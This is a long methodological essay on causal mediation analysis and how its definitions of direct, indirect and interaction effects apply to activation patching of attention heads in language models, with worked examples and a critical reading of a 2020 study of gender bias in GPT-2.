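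Whether to count the interaction as mediated depends on the question. It would vanish if the mediator did not respond to the input, which is an argument for counting it, but it would also vanish if the input acted only through the mediator, so I don't think the arithmetic settles it. The owed share measures how much of the effect blocking the mediator's response would remove, and the explained share measures how much changing the mediator alone would produce. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, point out that statisticians often treat the interaction as a nuisance, and argue that it can be clinically informative, which is a good reason to report it separately.

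VanderWeele later added a fourth part by splitting the direct effect. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives the general formulas, which for a fixed mediator value $m_0$ amount to

$$TE = CDE(m_0) + INT_{ref}(m_0) + INT + NIE, \qquad INT_{ref}(m_0) = NDE - CDE(m_0).$$

$CDE(m_0)$ is the controlled direct effect with the mediator fixed at $m_0$. The reference interaction, $INT_{ref}$, is how much the direct effect changes when the mediator moves from $m_0$ to the value it naturally has under the reference input. It depends on the mediator's level but not on the input changing the mediator, so it does not count as mediation.

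This accounts for the 3 points that were missing in the student example when we used only the coefficients. With $y = 40 + 4x + 3m + xm$ and $m_0 = 0$, the controlled direct effect is 4 and the NIE is 6. Students outside the programme do one hour of homework, and the programme is worth 1 point more at that level than with no homework, so the reference interaction is 1. The mediated interaction is 2, which brings the total effect to 4 + 1 + 2 + 6 = 13. If we instead fix homework at 3 hours, the controlled direct effect is 7 and the reference interaction is −2, and the other two parts don't change.

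Ablation measurements include the fourth part, the reference interaction. A researcher who sets a head's output to $m_0$ on both prompts and measures how much the total effect shrinks gets $TE - CDE(m_0)$, which contains that interaction. Suppose $y = xm$ and the head's output is 1 on both prompts. Setting the output to zero eliminates 100% of the effect, but the head mediates none of it, because its output is the same on both prompts. Li and colleagues calculated their ablation percentages for Pythia-410M this way, so those percentages do not measure the fraction mediated.

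### Opposing effects and small totals

Even without interaction, the fraction mediated can be meaningless. Let $y = -4x + 5m$ with $m = x$. When $x$ increases by 1, the direct effect is −4, the indirect effect is 5 and the total effect is 1. The fraction mediated is 500%, whether we compute it as indirect/total or as 1 − direct/total. It can't be read as a share of the total effect, because the direct and indirect effects partly cancel.

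*Mediation analysis in epidemiology* (2013) gives the example of people who walk to work. Walking gives them exercise, which protects against heart disease, but also exposes them to air pollution, which promotes it. If air pollution is the mediator, the indirect effect is harmful and the direct effect is protective. The two could cancel exactly, and the total effect, which is the fraction's denominator, would then be zero even though air pollution does harm.

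The fraction is also unstable when the total effect is near zero. In the example above, the mediator contributes 5 units. If the direct effect were −4.9, the total would be 0.1 and the fraction would be 5,000%. If it were −5.1, the total would be −0.1 and the fraction would be −5,000%. A small error in measuring the total effect can therefore change both the size and the sign of the fraction.

Teaching slides from Queen's University (2024) recommend the proportion mediated as a summary when the direct and indirect effects have the same sign. They warn that the proportion can exceed 100% or fall below zero when the signs differ, and advise against using it alone as evidence for or against mediation. The same caution applies to networks, where the total effect on the output can be small even though one head has a strong effect, because other heads cancel it.

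### Averaging over prompts

A study of a language model usually covers many pairs of prompts, and there are two ways to average a fraction over them. Suppose a head's NIE is 4 out of a total effect of 10 on one pair, and 0.3 out of 0.1 on another. The fractions are 40% and 300%, and their mean is 170%. Averaging the effects first and then dividing gives 2.15/5.05, or 43%. The ratio of the averages is itself a weighted average of the individual fractions:

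$$\frac{\sum_i NIE_i}{\sum_i TE_i} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{NIE_i}{TE_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{TE_i}{\sum_j TE_j}.$$

Dividing the average indirect effect by the average total effect weights each pair's fraction by its total effect, so a pair on which the model hardly reacts has little influence. In a plain mean of the fractions, such a pair counts as much as any other and often has the most extreme value. The ratio of averages also follows more naturally from Pearl's definitions, which average the effects over units.

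The ratio of averages has weaknesses too. If half the pairs go from "nurse" to "man" and the other half from "man" to "nurse", the total effects have opposite signs and nearly cancel, which leaves the denominator close to zero. The researcher has to use the same direction for every pair.

Averages can also hide interactions. Suppose a head is part of an AND on half the prompts and part of an OR on the other half. The average NDE and NIE are both 0.5, the average INT is zero and the average total effect is 1. Both shares are 50% on average, although each is 0% or 100% on every prompt. Agreement between the two averaged shares is reassuring only if the interaction is also small on individual prompts.

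### The scale of the outcome

The fraction also depends on the units of the outcome. Consider a model that chooses between two answers. Under the reference input, the log-odds of the first answer, which equal the logit difference, are −4. Changing only the mediator adds 2, changing everything else adds 2, and changing both adds 4. On this scale there is no interaction. The table converts the same four outcomes to other scales:

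| Scale | Nothing changed | Everything but the mediator | Only the mediator | Everything | Explained share | Owed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.500 | 21% | 79% |
| Log-probability | −4.02 | −2.13 | −2.13 | −0.69 | 57% | 43% |
| Perplexity | 55.6 | 8.4 | 8.4 | 2.0 | 88% | 12% |

Differences in log-probability correspond to ratios of probabilities. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) calculates its "Mediation Fraction" using perplexity, which for a single token is 1 divided by its probability. For the same network and intervention, the explained share ranges from 21% to 88% depending on the scale. The sign of the interaction also depends on the scale. The two changes together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects when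 measured in probabilities, but a smaller one when measured in log-probabilities.

Epidemiologists have the same problem, because they often report effects as ratios. For rare outcomes, VanderWeele gives a formula for the proportion mediated in terms of the direct and indirect odds ratios:

$$\frac{OR_{DE}\,(OR_{IE} - 1)}{OR_{DE}\,OR_{IE} - 1}.$$

Suppose the risk of a disease is 1% under the reference condition, 2% when everything except the mediator changes, and 6% when the mediator changes too. The direct odds ratio is roughly 2 and the indirect one roughly 3, so the formula gives a mediated fraction of 2 × 2/5 = 80%. Risk differences give the same fraction, (6 − 2)/(6 − 1), because the formula converts the ratios back into differences. Dividing the logarithm of the indirect ratio by the logarithm of the total ratio would instead give 61%.

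For common outcomes (10% is a frequent cutoff), VanderWeele warns against judging mediation by how much an odds ratio falls when a researcher adds the mediator to a logistic regression. Adding variables tends to raise the exposure's coefficient even when they are not confounders. This can offset the drop caused by mediation, so the coefficient may hardly change even when mediation is present. A researcher who can compute a network's four outcomes directly does not need this regression, but still has to choose a scale.

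The right scale depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how often a model will write "he" needs probabilities. The logit difference has the advantages described earlier for tracing what heads add to the residual stream. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results, since otherwise they could pick the one that gives the most impressive percentage.

### The normalised patching score

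Zhang and Nanda's scale for activation patching, where 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery, comes from the formula

$$s = \frac{Y_{\text{patched}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}}{Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

When the patch restores a clean value in a corrupted run, we can take the corrupted prompt as the reference input $x^*$ and the clean prompt as the changed input $x$. The patched outcome is then $Y(x^*, M(x))$, and the score is NIE/TE, the explained share. In their example, this is the share of the change from the Colosseum's answer to the Eiffel Tower's answer that one component can produce alone.

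If the patch instead puts a corrupted value into a clean run, the patched outcome is $Y(x, M(x^*))$ and the same formula gives $s$ = NDE/TE. The share of the effect owed to mediation is then $1 - s$, which some researchers would report directly as the fraction of the clean behaviour lost. For an AND, restoring the head in a corrupted run recovers none of the effect, while corrupting it in a clean run removes all of it.

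These labels depend on which prompt is the reference, and taking the clean prompt as the reference swaps the two shares. In the table for $y = x + 2m + 3xm$, changing $x$ from 1 back to 0 has a total effect of −6 and a natural indirect effect of 1 − 6 = −5. The explained share is therefore 83%, which was the owed share when $x$ went from 0 to 1. The patched run and its score are the same in both cases, so a paper should state the direction of the change as well as the score.

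Papers also differ in what they call the "natural indirect effect". Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, take the corrupted prompt as the baseline and show that restoring a head measures Pearl's NIE, which they call the pure indirect effect, while corrupting one measures that effect plus the interaction. They use "natural indirect effect" for the second quantity because they regard corrupting as the current default. They find that the two quantities can rank a model's heads quite differently. Two papers that report different "natural indirect effects" for the same head may therefore have measured different quantities.

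Scores below 0 or above 1 are valid. The explained share is negative when the NIE and the total effect have opposite signs. With $y = 3x - m$ and $m = x$, the total effect is 2 and the NIE is −1, so the score is −0.5. The head partly offsets the change that the rest of the network produces. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found many negative values in a vision–language model and suggest that some heads carry signals that conflict with the correct output.

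A score exceeds 1 when NDE + INT has the opposite sign to the total effect. Changing the head alone then moves the outcome further than changing the whole input does, because the other components partly offset the head's effect when they also receive the new input. The example with effects of −4 and 5 has a score of 5. Cutting scores off at 0 and 1 would hide the opposing effects that produce negative scores and scores above 1.

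The scores of different heads also do not have to add up to 1. In the earlier example with $y = zw$, the effects along the three paths were 1, 2 and 1, but the total effect was 7. As fractions of the total, they are about 14%, 29% and 14%. Dividing by their sum of 4 instead would give 25%, 50% and 25%, which add up to 100% but leave out the 3 units of interaction. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* criticises an earlier method by Albert and Nelson for dividing by such a sum, because the resulting fractions are not comparable to the proportion mediated.

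### When one percentage is enough

A single percentage is safe to use if three conditions hold. The interaction must be small compared with the total effect, on individual prompts as well as on average, so that the explained and owed shares are nearly equal. The direct and indirect effects must have the same sign. The total effect must be large enough that small errors in it do not change the percentage much. Even then, the percentage applies only to the particular change of input, set of prompts and outcome scale, so a report should include all three and the averaging method.

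Checking whether these conditions hold takes one more patched run per head and pair of prompts than the usual three-run experiment. A researcher can then calculate the NDE, NIE and INT from the four outcomes. If the conditions don't hold, it is better to report the effects in their original units. For Pearl's programme, the report would say that the pass rate rose by 46 points: 32 with homework unchanged, 3.5 from the extra homework alone, and 10.5 only when students had both the programme and the extra homework.

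## Which assumptions does a neural network satisfy, and which remain?

Nobody can observe the mixed outcomes in people, so a researcher has to infer their averages from students who each lived through only one version of events. This inference holds only under certain assumptions. An effect is called identifiable if the data and the assumptions together allow only one value for it. With a trained network, a researcher can produce the mixed outcomes directly, so most, but not all, of these assumptions are unnecessary.

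### What researchers have to assume about people

*Mediation misgivings* (Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose, 2014) sets out the usual conditions for estimating natural direct and indirect effects. In the student example, these mostly concern confounders, or common causes. Once the researcher has adjusted for measured traits by comparing only students who share them, no other factor may influence more than one of attendance, homework and the exam score. The programme must also not affect anything that influences both homework and the score.

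Assigning students to the programme at random removes any common cause of attendance and the other two variables, but not common causes of homework and the score. Suppose motivated students do more homework and also score higher for other reasons. Outside the programme, the students who do more than three hours are mostly the motivated ones, while inside it many do so because the programme encourages them. Comparing students with equal homework therefore compares motivated outsiders with less motivated participants, which underestimates the direct effect. Charles Judd and David Kenny warned about such confounders in 1981, but Baron and Kenny's standard 1986 article did not mention them. According to Pearl, most researchers in the social and psychological sciences then ignored the problem.

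A confounder that the programme affects is harder to handle. Perhaps the programme makes students more interested in the subject, and interest raises both homework and scores. If the researcher leaves interest out, the effect of homework on scores is confounded, but adjusting for interest as a background trait ignores that the programme changed it. Controlled direct effects can still be estimated in this case, because they do not depend on how much homework each student would have done in the other condition.

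### The mediation formula

The inference from data to a mixed outcome takes three steps. Leaving out measured traits for the moment,

$$
\begin{aligned}
E[Y(x, M(x^*))] &= \sum_m E[\,Y(x,m) \mid M(x^*) = m\,]\; P(M(x^*) = m) \\
&= \sum_m E[\,Y(x,m)\,]\; P(M(x^*) = m) \\
&= \sum_m E[\,Y \mid x, m\,]\; P(m \mid x^*).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line only sorts students by the homework they would do outside the programme. The second line relies on cross-world independence, the assumption that this amount of homework carries no information about how they would score inside the programme with homework $m$. It is called "cross-world" because the two quantities belong to two scenarios, or "worlds", that cannot both happen to the same student. The third line replaces hypothetical averages with observed ones, which requires that there be no confounding.

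Subtracting the average outcome in the reference condition gives the natural direct effect, and the same reasoning gives the indirect one:

$$
\begin{aligned}
NDE &= \sum_m \big( E[Y \mid x, m] - E[Y \mid x^*, m] \big)\, P(m \mid x^*) \\
NIE &= \sum_m E[Y \mid x^*, m]\, \big( P(m \mid x) - P(m \mid x^*) \big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Pearl calls these equations the mediation formula. The first is the weighted average of controlled direct effects that gave 32 points for Pearl's invented programme. If gender influences attendance, homework and scores, the researcher applies the formula to boys and girls separately and averages the results. With 32 points for boys, 20 for girls and equal numbers of each, the natural direct effect would be 26 points.

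The formula also needs data on every combination that appears in it. If the programme leads some students to do ten hours of homework a week and nobody outside it does, the researcher has no data for $E[Y \mid x^*, 10]$ and can only extrapolate.

### Sequential ignorability and Pearl's weaker conditions

In 2010 the political scientists Kosuke Imai, Luke Keele and Teppei Yamamoto stated the assumptions behind the formula in a compact form, which they called sequential ignorability. Let $W$ be a set of measured traits that the programme does not affect, and let $\perp$ mean "is independent of". For any conditions $x$ and $x'$, whether or not they are the same,

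$$X \perp \{Y(x', m),\, M(x)\} \mid W \qquad\text{and}\qquad Y(x', m) \perp M(x) \mid X, W.$$

These assumptions mean that attendance is as good as random among students with the same traits, and homework is as good as random among those who also have the same attendance. They include cross-world independence because $x$ and $x'$ may differ.

Pearl's 2014 review argues that these conditions are stricter than necessary and proposes four others:

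- A-1: the programme affects no trait in $W$.
- A-2: $M(x) \perp Y(x', m) \mid W$, so the traits in $W$ account for everything that homework and the score have in common apart from the programme.
- A-3: the researcher can identify the programme's effect on homework at each level of $W$ by some means.
- A-4: the researcher can identify the joint effect of programme and homework on the score at each level of $W$ by some means.

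The words "by some means" matter when attendance is not as good as random, for example because hidden factors such as conditions at home influence both enrolment and homework. Suppose a questionnaire records how important students think homework is. If the programme changes homework only by changing that belief, and the hidden factors do not influence the belief directly, the researcher can estimate the programme's effect on the belief and the belief's effect on homework, then combine the two. Pearl's conditions also allow the researcher to adjust for different traits when estimating different relationships, which matters because adjusting for every trait at once can create confounding that separate adjustments avoid.

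Imai, Keele, Dustin Tingley and Yamamoto replied in a published comment on Pearl's article that the difference has little practical relevance. They proved that the two sets of conditions are equivalent when the researcher assigns the treatment at random. They argued that in studies without random assignment, researchers rarely know enough about the hidden factors to use the extra freedom, and recommended sensitivity analysis, which calculates how badly an assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. Pearl answered that adjusting for a seemingly irrelevant trait can destroy the as-if-random condition, and that nobody can judge this without drawing the causal graph. The two sides disagreed about which traits to adjust for, but both sets of conditions contain the cross-world assumption.

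### Why no experiment can test the cross-world assumption

Randomly assigning both the programme and the amount of homework would ensure A-3 and A-4, but not A-2. Pearl acknowledges that no experimental design can create the independence in A-2, which must hold naturally in the population. This is why a four-group trial and a survey could not settle whether giving everyone the drug in the earlier aspirin example would cure half of the patients or none.

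A two-period trial comes closest to a test. A school could record each student's homework during a term without the programme, then put the same student in the programme the next term and enforce the recorded amount. But by then the student is older and has already studied for a term. The result equals $Y(x, M(x^*))$ only if the first term had no lasting effect on the student, which is a further assumption.

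Naimi and colleagues object that beliefs about natural effects can therefore never be confirmed or refuted with data. They also doubt that the effects correspond to any policy. For example, women on hormone replacement therapy see doctors more often and so have more mammograms, which detect more breast cancers. A health service can offer mammograms to a defined group of women, but it cannot give an untreated woman exactly the screening she would have had on the therapy. Naimi and colleagues advise epidemiologists to estimate controlled direct effects instead. They add that detailed proposals for "freezing" a mediator usually amount to a controlled effect in a larger graph, as with the nicotine-free cigarette.

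Robins and Richardson argue that a causal graph implies claims that span two worlds only when it is read as structural equations with independent unobserved factors, and not when it is read as a summary of what experiments would find. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also cite Andrews and Didelez (2021) for cases in which the natural indirect effect does not isolate the effect through the mediator.

Structural modellers reply that cross-world independence is a familiar kind of assumption. In a structural causal model, a student has the same unobserved factors $u_M$ and $u_Y$ in both worlds. $M(x^*)$ varies between students only because of $u_M$, and $Y(x, m)$ only because of $u_Y$. If these two factors are independent, cross-world independence follows. Pearl considers this a conceptually meaningful claim, not substantially different from the "no common causes" assumptions that researchers routinely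 make.

The reply shows what one would have to believe, and a subject expert can argue about whether homework and scores share hidden causes, but the reply doesn't make the belief testable. The critics go too far when they say natural effects can never guide policy, since a manufacturer who removes nicotine from cigarettes may well produce such an effect. But no similar intervention is foreseeable for mammograms.

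### The recanting witness

A confounder that the treatment affects rules out identification even if the researcher can run every possible experiment. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) proved this in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* and called the obstacle a recanting witness. For a chosen set of paths from $X$ to $Y$, a recanting witness is a variable $R$, other than $X$, that lies on one of the chosen paths and also has a path to $Y$ outside the set. $R$ has to behave as if $X$ had changed along the chosen path and as if it hadn't along the other, like a witness who changes his story. Naimi and colleagues apply the name to $X$ itself, which the original definition excludes.

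For example, the AIDS drug AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches don't. Suppose a researcher asks how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia is a recanting witness for this question, because it affects survival both through antibiotics and directly. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

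The smallest case has four variables, with arrows $X \to R$, $R \to M$, $M \to Y$ and $R \to Y$. The natural indirect effect through $M$ requires $M$ to respond to the new value $R(x)$ while $Y$ receives the old value $R(x^*)$ directly. One therefore has to know how the two values pair up within the same person. Avin and colleagues construct two models that differ only in this pairing. Each population consists of three equally large groups, and $X$ moves from 0 to 1:

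| Group | $R$ in population A | $R$ in population B |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Second third | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0 |
| Last third | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

In both populations, $R$ is 1 for two thirds of people before $X$ is changed and for one third afterward. Let $M$ copy $R$. Let $Y$ be 1 if $M$ or $R$ is 1, and otherwise let $Y$ be 1 with probability one half. All experiments then give the same results in A and B. For instance, changing $X$ lowers the probability that $Y = 1$ from 5/6 to 2/3 in both.

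The mixed outcome combines the new $M$ with the old $R$. In population A, everyone has $R = 1$ either before or after the change, so $Y$ is always 1 and the natural indirect effect is 1 − 5/6 = 1/6. In population B, the last third has $R = 0$ both before and after the change, so the probability that $Y = 1$ stays at 5/6 and the effect is zero.

Avin and colleagues prove that when no hidden factor affects more than one variable, experiments identify a path-specific effect exactly when there is no recanting witness. In linear models, the effect can be identified even with a recanting witness, because the average of a sum depends only on the average of each term, not on how the terms pair up. Pearl extends this result to models with a product term and known coefficients. Imai and colleagues object that this requires the coefficients to be the same for everybody. If the strength of the interaction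 varies from person to person, the effect is again unidentifiable.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops the idea behind the nicotine-free cigarette into a theory that uses no nested counterfactuals and that future randomised trials could test. Its results are closely tied to those of the nested approach under a structural model, except where there is a recanting witness.

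### The same assumptions in a trained network

A researcher who compares "The nurse said that" with "The man said that" chooses the prompt, so no hidden factor can influence both the choice and the network's response. The input's effects on the attention head and on the output are therefore unconfounded, as in a randomised trial.

A neural network violates the assumption that the mediator and the outcome have no common causes, but this does no harm in a patched run. The rest of the sentence and the components in earlier layers influence both the attention head and the output. Those components also respond to the changed noun, so the treatment affects some of the confounders, which is the worst case in epidemiology. In a patched run, the confounders keep the values they have for the prompt being run, but they no longer determine the head's value because the researcher overwrites it.

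Cross-world independence similarly becomes unnecessary. The researcher saves the head's value in one run and patches it into the other. This is like the two-term school trial with a perfect reset, because the first run leaves the weights unchanged. The researcher therefore measures the left-hand side of the derivation above directly and does not need the second and third steps.

| Assumption | In people | In a trained network |
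|---|---|---|
| Nothing influences both the treatment and the mediator or outcome | Random assignment ensures it | Holds, since the researcher chooses the prompt |
| Nothing unmeasured influences both the mediator and the outcome | Researchers adjust for measured traits and hope that they suffice | Unnecessary, since the patch sets the head's value |
| The treatment affects no confounder of mediator and outcome | Necessary for natural effects, except in some parametric models | Usually false, but harmless |
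| Cross-world independence | No experiment can test it | Unnecessary if both runs use the same prompt |
| The causal graph is right | Comes from background knowledge | Known from the network's code |
| Data exist for every combination of treatment and mediator | Often doubtful | The researcher can create any combination, including unnatural ones |

To measure a natural effect, a researcher has to patch each sentence with the head output saved from its own reference prompt. Suppose that a head outputs 1 on the reference prompt for sentence A and 0 on the reference prompt for sentence B. After the noun changes, the outcome equals the head's output in A and 1 minus the head's output in B. Patching each sentence with its own saved value gives an outcome of 1 in both. Drawing the saved value at random from the two sentences gives 0.5 on average, which is also what the mediation formula gives for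 the pooled data. The results differ because the head's reference value and the network's response to it vary together across sentences, so cross-world independence is false for this set of prompts.

The researcher also needs access to the network's internal values, since someone who can only send prompts and read answers faces nearly the same limits as an epidemiologist. If the outcome is a text that the model samples word by word, the random draws are part of the unit, so the researcher must use the same draws in every run to compare single texts, or do many runs to compare averages.

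### Does every head face a recanting witness?

Vaidvanathan and colleagues claim that the residual stream guarantees a recanting witness for every mediator. The stream feeds an attention head and also continues past it to later layers, so it lies on a path through the head and on a path around it. They infer that patching may fail to isolate a component's own contribution.

The description of the graph is right except for heads in the first layer. There, the residual stream consists only of the embeddings, which are the input text in another form, and the definition of a recanting witness excludes the input. For later heads, the stream is a recanting witness, and many earlier components may be too.

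The theorem of Avin and colleagues barely applies to neural networks. It concerns a researcher who knows the results of all experiments on a population but cannot see how the same individual responds in both conditions. In their example, a researcher could tell populations A and B apart by running the same individual twice and recording both values of $R$. In a network, a researcher can do this for each prompt. They can also send different values of $R$ along different connections, which the theorem's hypothetical experimenter cannot do. The effect through a head can therefore be estimated.

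A proof by Vaidvanathan and colleagues confirms this. Let $h$ be the head's output and $r$ everything else in the stream once the layer's heads have added their outputs, with $h^*$ and $r^*$ for the reference input, and let $\Phi$ stand for the rest of the network. The two mediated effects are

$$NIE = \Phi(r^* + h) - \Phi(r^* + h^*), \qquad TIE = \Phi(r + h) - \Phi(r + h^*).$$

A researcher can obtain all four terms by running the network. The proof also shows that the NIE is the path-specific effect with every connection that bypasses the head kept at its reference value.

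The worry about isolation is better founded. In the NIE, the change enters only through the head, but the size of the effect still depends on $r^*$ because $\Phi$ is nonlinear. If $\Phi$ computes an AND, for instance, the NIE is zero because the reference input does not supply the other change that the outcome requires. The NIE and the TIE both measure an effect through the head, but against different backgrounds.

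An effect "through the head" also covers many paths. In GPT-2 small, the output of a head in the tenth of the 12 layers can pass through or skip the feed-forward layer in its own layer. In each of the two remaining layers, it can pass through one of 12 heads or none, and then through the feed-forward layer or not. That makes 2 × 26 × 26 = 1,352 paths to the logits, even without distinguishing positions in the text, and patching the head's output affects all of them. To isolate a single path, a researcher has to patch individual connections, as in the three-run calculation for $X \to Z \to W \to Y$.

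### What access to the network does not settle

Some requirements concern what the researcher compares, so no number of forward passes can meet them. One is that an edit to the input must change only what it is meant to change. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the gender that the noun suggests, but it also removes an occupation from the sentence. The effect of the word swap is exact, but attributing it to gender is an interpretation, because a head that responds to occupations could produce part of it. The researcher controls which input the network receives, but gender is still confounded with occupation within the edit itself. One check is to use several edits that share only the intended difference, such as "king" and "queen" alongside "nurse" and "man", and see whether the head's effect persists.

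The mediator also has to be a sensible unit. The definitions apply to any collection of internal numbers, so half the entries of a head's output, together with ten arbitrary values from a feed-forward layer, have a valid natural indirect effect. That effect helps explain how the network works only if the collection has a function of its own, which has to be shown with other evidence.

For one pair of prompts, the natural effects can be computed exactly, with no sampling error. But Pearl's $E$ is an average over a population, and a set of similar sentences written for an experiment may not represent many other prompts. A paper should therefore state which prompts its average is meant to describe and how the researcher sampled them.

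A combination of treatment and mediator that never occurs in people leaves a gap in the data, whereas a patched run of a network always returns a number, even if no text could put the network in that state. The number correctly describes what the network computes in that state, but we may learn little from it about how the network processes real text.

Finally, all four outcomes together determine the size of the mediated interaction, but the researcher still has to decide whether to count it as part of the head's share. It's best to make this choice between the NIE and the TIE before running the patches, as with the outcome scale.

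## How was mediation analysis first applied to attention?

In 2020, Jesse Vig, Sebastian Gehrmann and their colleagues used Pearl's definitions to find out which parts of a language model carry gender bias. They studied OpenAI's GPT-2 models, released in 2019, and treated attention heads and single entries of the models' internal vectors ("neurons") as mediators. Later studies copied much of the design.

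### A ratio as the outcome

For each prompt, Vig and colleagues chose a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation. The outcome is the ratio of their probabilities:

$$Y = \frac{p(\text{anti-stereotypical})}{p(\text{stereotypical})}.$$

A value below 1 means that the model favours the stereotype. All effects are proportional changes from the ratio on the original prompt:

$$TE = \frac{Y(x)}{Y(x^*)} - 1, \qquad NDE = \frac{Y(x, M(x^*))}{Y(x^*)} - 1, \qquad NIE = \frac{Y(x^*, M(x))}{Y(x^*)} - 1.$$

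Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio of "he" to "she" from 0.14 to 13.1, so the total effect is 13.1/0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6. An effect of 1 means the ratio doubled.

Dividing by the starting ratio compensates for large differences between prompts, but it skews averages upward, because an effect can be any size above zero but can't go below −1. If the ratio doubles on one prompt and halves on another, the effects are 1 and −0.5, which average 0.25 even though the two changes cancel on a log scale. Prompts with a very low starting ratio can also dominate the average. In GPT-2 small, the average total effect was 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones.

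### Two kinds of prompts

The nurse example is one of 2,873 prompts, which combine 169 professions with 17 templates such as "The … said that" and "The … slept because". The edit replaces a stereotypically female profession with "man" and a stereotypically male one with "woman". Vig and colleagues used these prompts to study neurons at the position of the profession word.

The experiments on attention heads used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. One prompt from the WinoBias dataset is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies that she is the farmer. The edit changes "she" to "he", and the outcome is the probability of "was screaming" divided by that of "was caring". If the model associates farmers with men, the edit should raise this ratio.

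The mediator is a head's attention weights from the pronoun to the rest of the prompt. The natural indirect effect is measured by running the "she" prompt with one head's weights copied from the "he" run. Suppose the head gives "nurse" a weight of 0.6 and "farmer" 0.1 after "she", and the reverse after "he". In the mixed run, the head takes most of its information from "farmer" although the prompt still contains "she". If this raised the ratio from 0.50 to 0.52, the head's indirect effect would be 0.04.

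Attention weights are a sensible mediator for these prompts. The pronoun is the last word, and GPT-2 computes each position only from that position and earlier ones, so the vectors for "nurse" and "farmer" are identical in the two plain runs. A head's output can therefore differ between those runs only through its attention weights or through the information it takes from the pronoun's own position.

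### Filtering by total effect

The Winobias development set contained 160 suitable prompts, and a similar dataset, Winogender, contained 44. For each model separately, Vig and colleagues then removed every prompt with a negative total effect, as well as the lowest quarter of those with a positive one. Most of their results on attention use the remaining prompts. The Winobias averages before and after filtering were:

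| Model | Parameters | Prompts kept (of 160) | Average TE, all prompts | Average TE, kept prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 82 million | 61 | 0.012 | 0.118 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 87 | 0.115 | 0.249 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 99 | 0.474 | 0.774 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 94 | 0.427 | 0.751 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 101 | 0.660 | 1.049 |

The filter kept three quarters of the prompts with a positive effect, so in DistilGPT-2 the edit must have had a positive effect on only about 81 of the 160 prompts. About as many would be expected by chance, yet filtering raised the average effect tenfold. Removing all negative effects guarantees a positive average for any model, even one without stereotypes. A randomly initialised GPT-2 small had an average total effect of 0.07 on Winobias.

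The filter can also make a head look more important than it would on all prompts, if the head happens to push the ratio up on the kept ones. Comparisons between models are less reliable too, because each model has its own set of kept prompts. But the unfiltered averages also tend to grow with model size, and the heads with the largest indirect effects overlapped considerably between the filtered and unfiltered data. The filter therefore seems to exaggerate the effects more than it changes which heads stand out.

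### A few heads in the middle layers

In GPT-2 small, the largest indirect effects came from a few heads in the middle layers. To find out how many heads matter, Vig and colleagues greedily built a set of heads, adding at each step the one that most increased the set's joint indirect effect. Ten heads matched the effect of swapping the attention weights of all 144, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. In the four smaller models, 6% to 8% of heads were enough to match the full effect on Winobias, and 4% to 5% on Winogender.

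Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, so all heads together have a smaller effect than the heads that increase it. For example, if some heads contribute 10 units in total and others contribute −6, a subset that contributes 4 has the same effect as all the heads combined.

The three strongest heads had different attention patterns. In the paper's example, one attended from the pronoun to the stereotypical person, another to the words after that person, and the third to the other person. Vig had already linked the first head to pronoun resolution in 2019 by looking at its attention weights.

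When the researchers swapped the weights of all heads at once, the indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in every model except DistilGPT-2. The pronoun can also affect the continuation directly, since "he" might make "was caring" less likely no matter which professions the sentence mentions.

The concentration in a few heads did not appear in a randomly initialised model, so it comes from training rather than the architecture. Transformer-XL and XLNet, which also predict text from left to right, gave similar results to GPT-2. Results were mixed for BERT and other masked models, which predict hidden words from the text on both sides. These models have no single obvious way to score a continuation of several words. The total effect in BERT-large ranged from 0.30 to 0.95 across the six scoring methods tested, and the concentration appeared with only some of them.

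### Do the direct and indirect effects add up?

Vig and colleagues found that the direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect, both for the strongest individual heads in GPT-2 small and for all heads together. They called this surprising for such a nonlinear model. In an appendix, they prove that the sum is exact if the following holds for every prompt:

$$Y(x) - Y(x, M(x^*)) = Y(x^*, M(x)) - Y(x^*).$$

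Before division by the starting ratio, the left side of the condition is the total indirect effect and the right side is Pearl's natural indirect effect, so the condition means that the mediated interaction is zero. The division does not change this, because the starting ratio is the same for all the effects on a prompt.

Whether a network meets the condition has to be tested. Both sides were calculated for every head on every Winobias example and divided by the starting ratio. A line fitted to the results had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of 0.00, so the two sides were nearly equal on average. But the $R^2$ was 0.78, so the line left 22% of the variation unexplained. Some heads must therefore interact with the rest of the network on some prompts.

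For a single head, comparing the sum of the direct and indirect effects with the total effect is also a weak test. Suppose the total effect is 0.25, the natural indirect effect is 0.01 and the total indirect effect is 0.02. The direct effect is then 0.23, so the direct and natural indirect effects add up to 0.24, or 96% of the total. But the share explained by mediation is 4%, while the share owed to mediation is 8%, twice as large. Swapping all heads at once is a harder test because the indirect effect is then large, and the sum was still close to the total effect.

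This may be partly because the effects are small. If the direct and indirect routes each multiply the ratio by 1.1, together they multiply it by 1.21, so the total effect is 0.21 and the sum of the two separate effects is 0.20. If each route doubles the ratio, the total effect is 3 and the sum is 2. On the kept prompts, the edit raised the ratio by an average of about 25% in GPT-2 small, so this kind of discrepancy would be slight.

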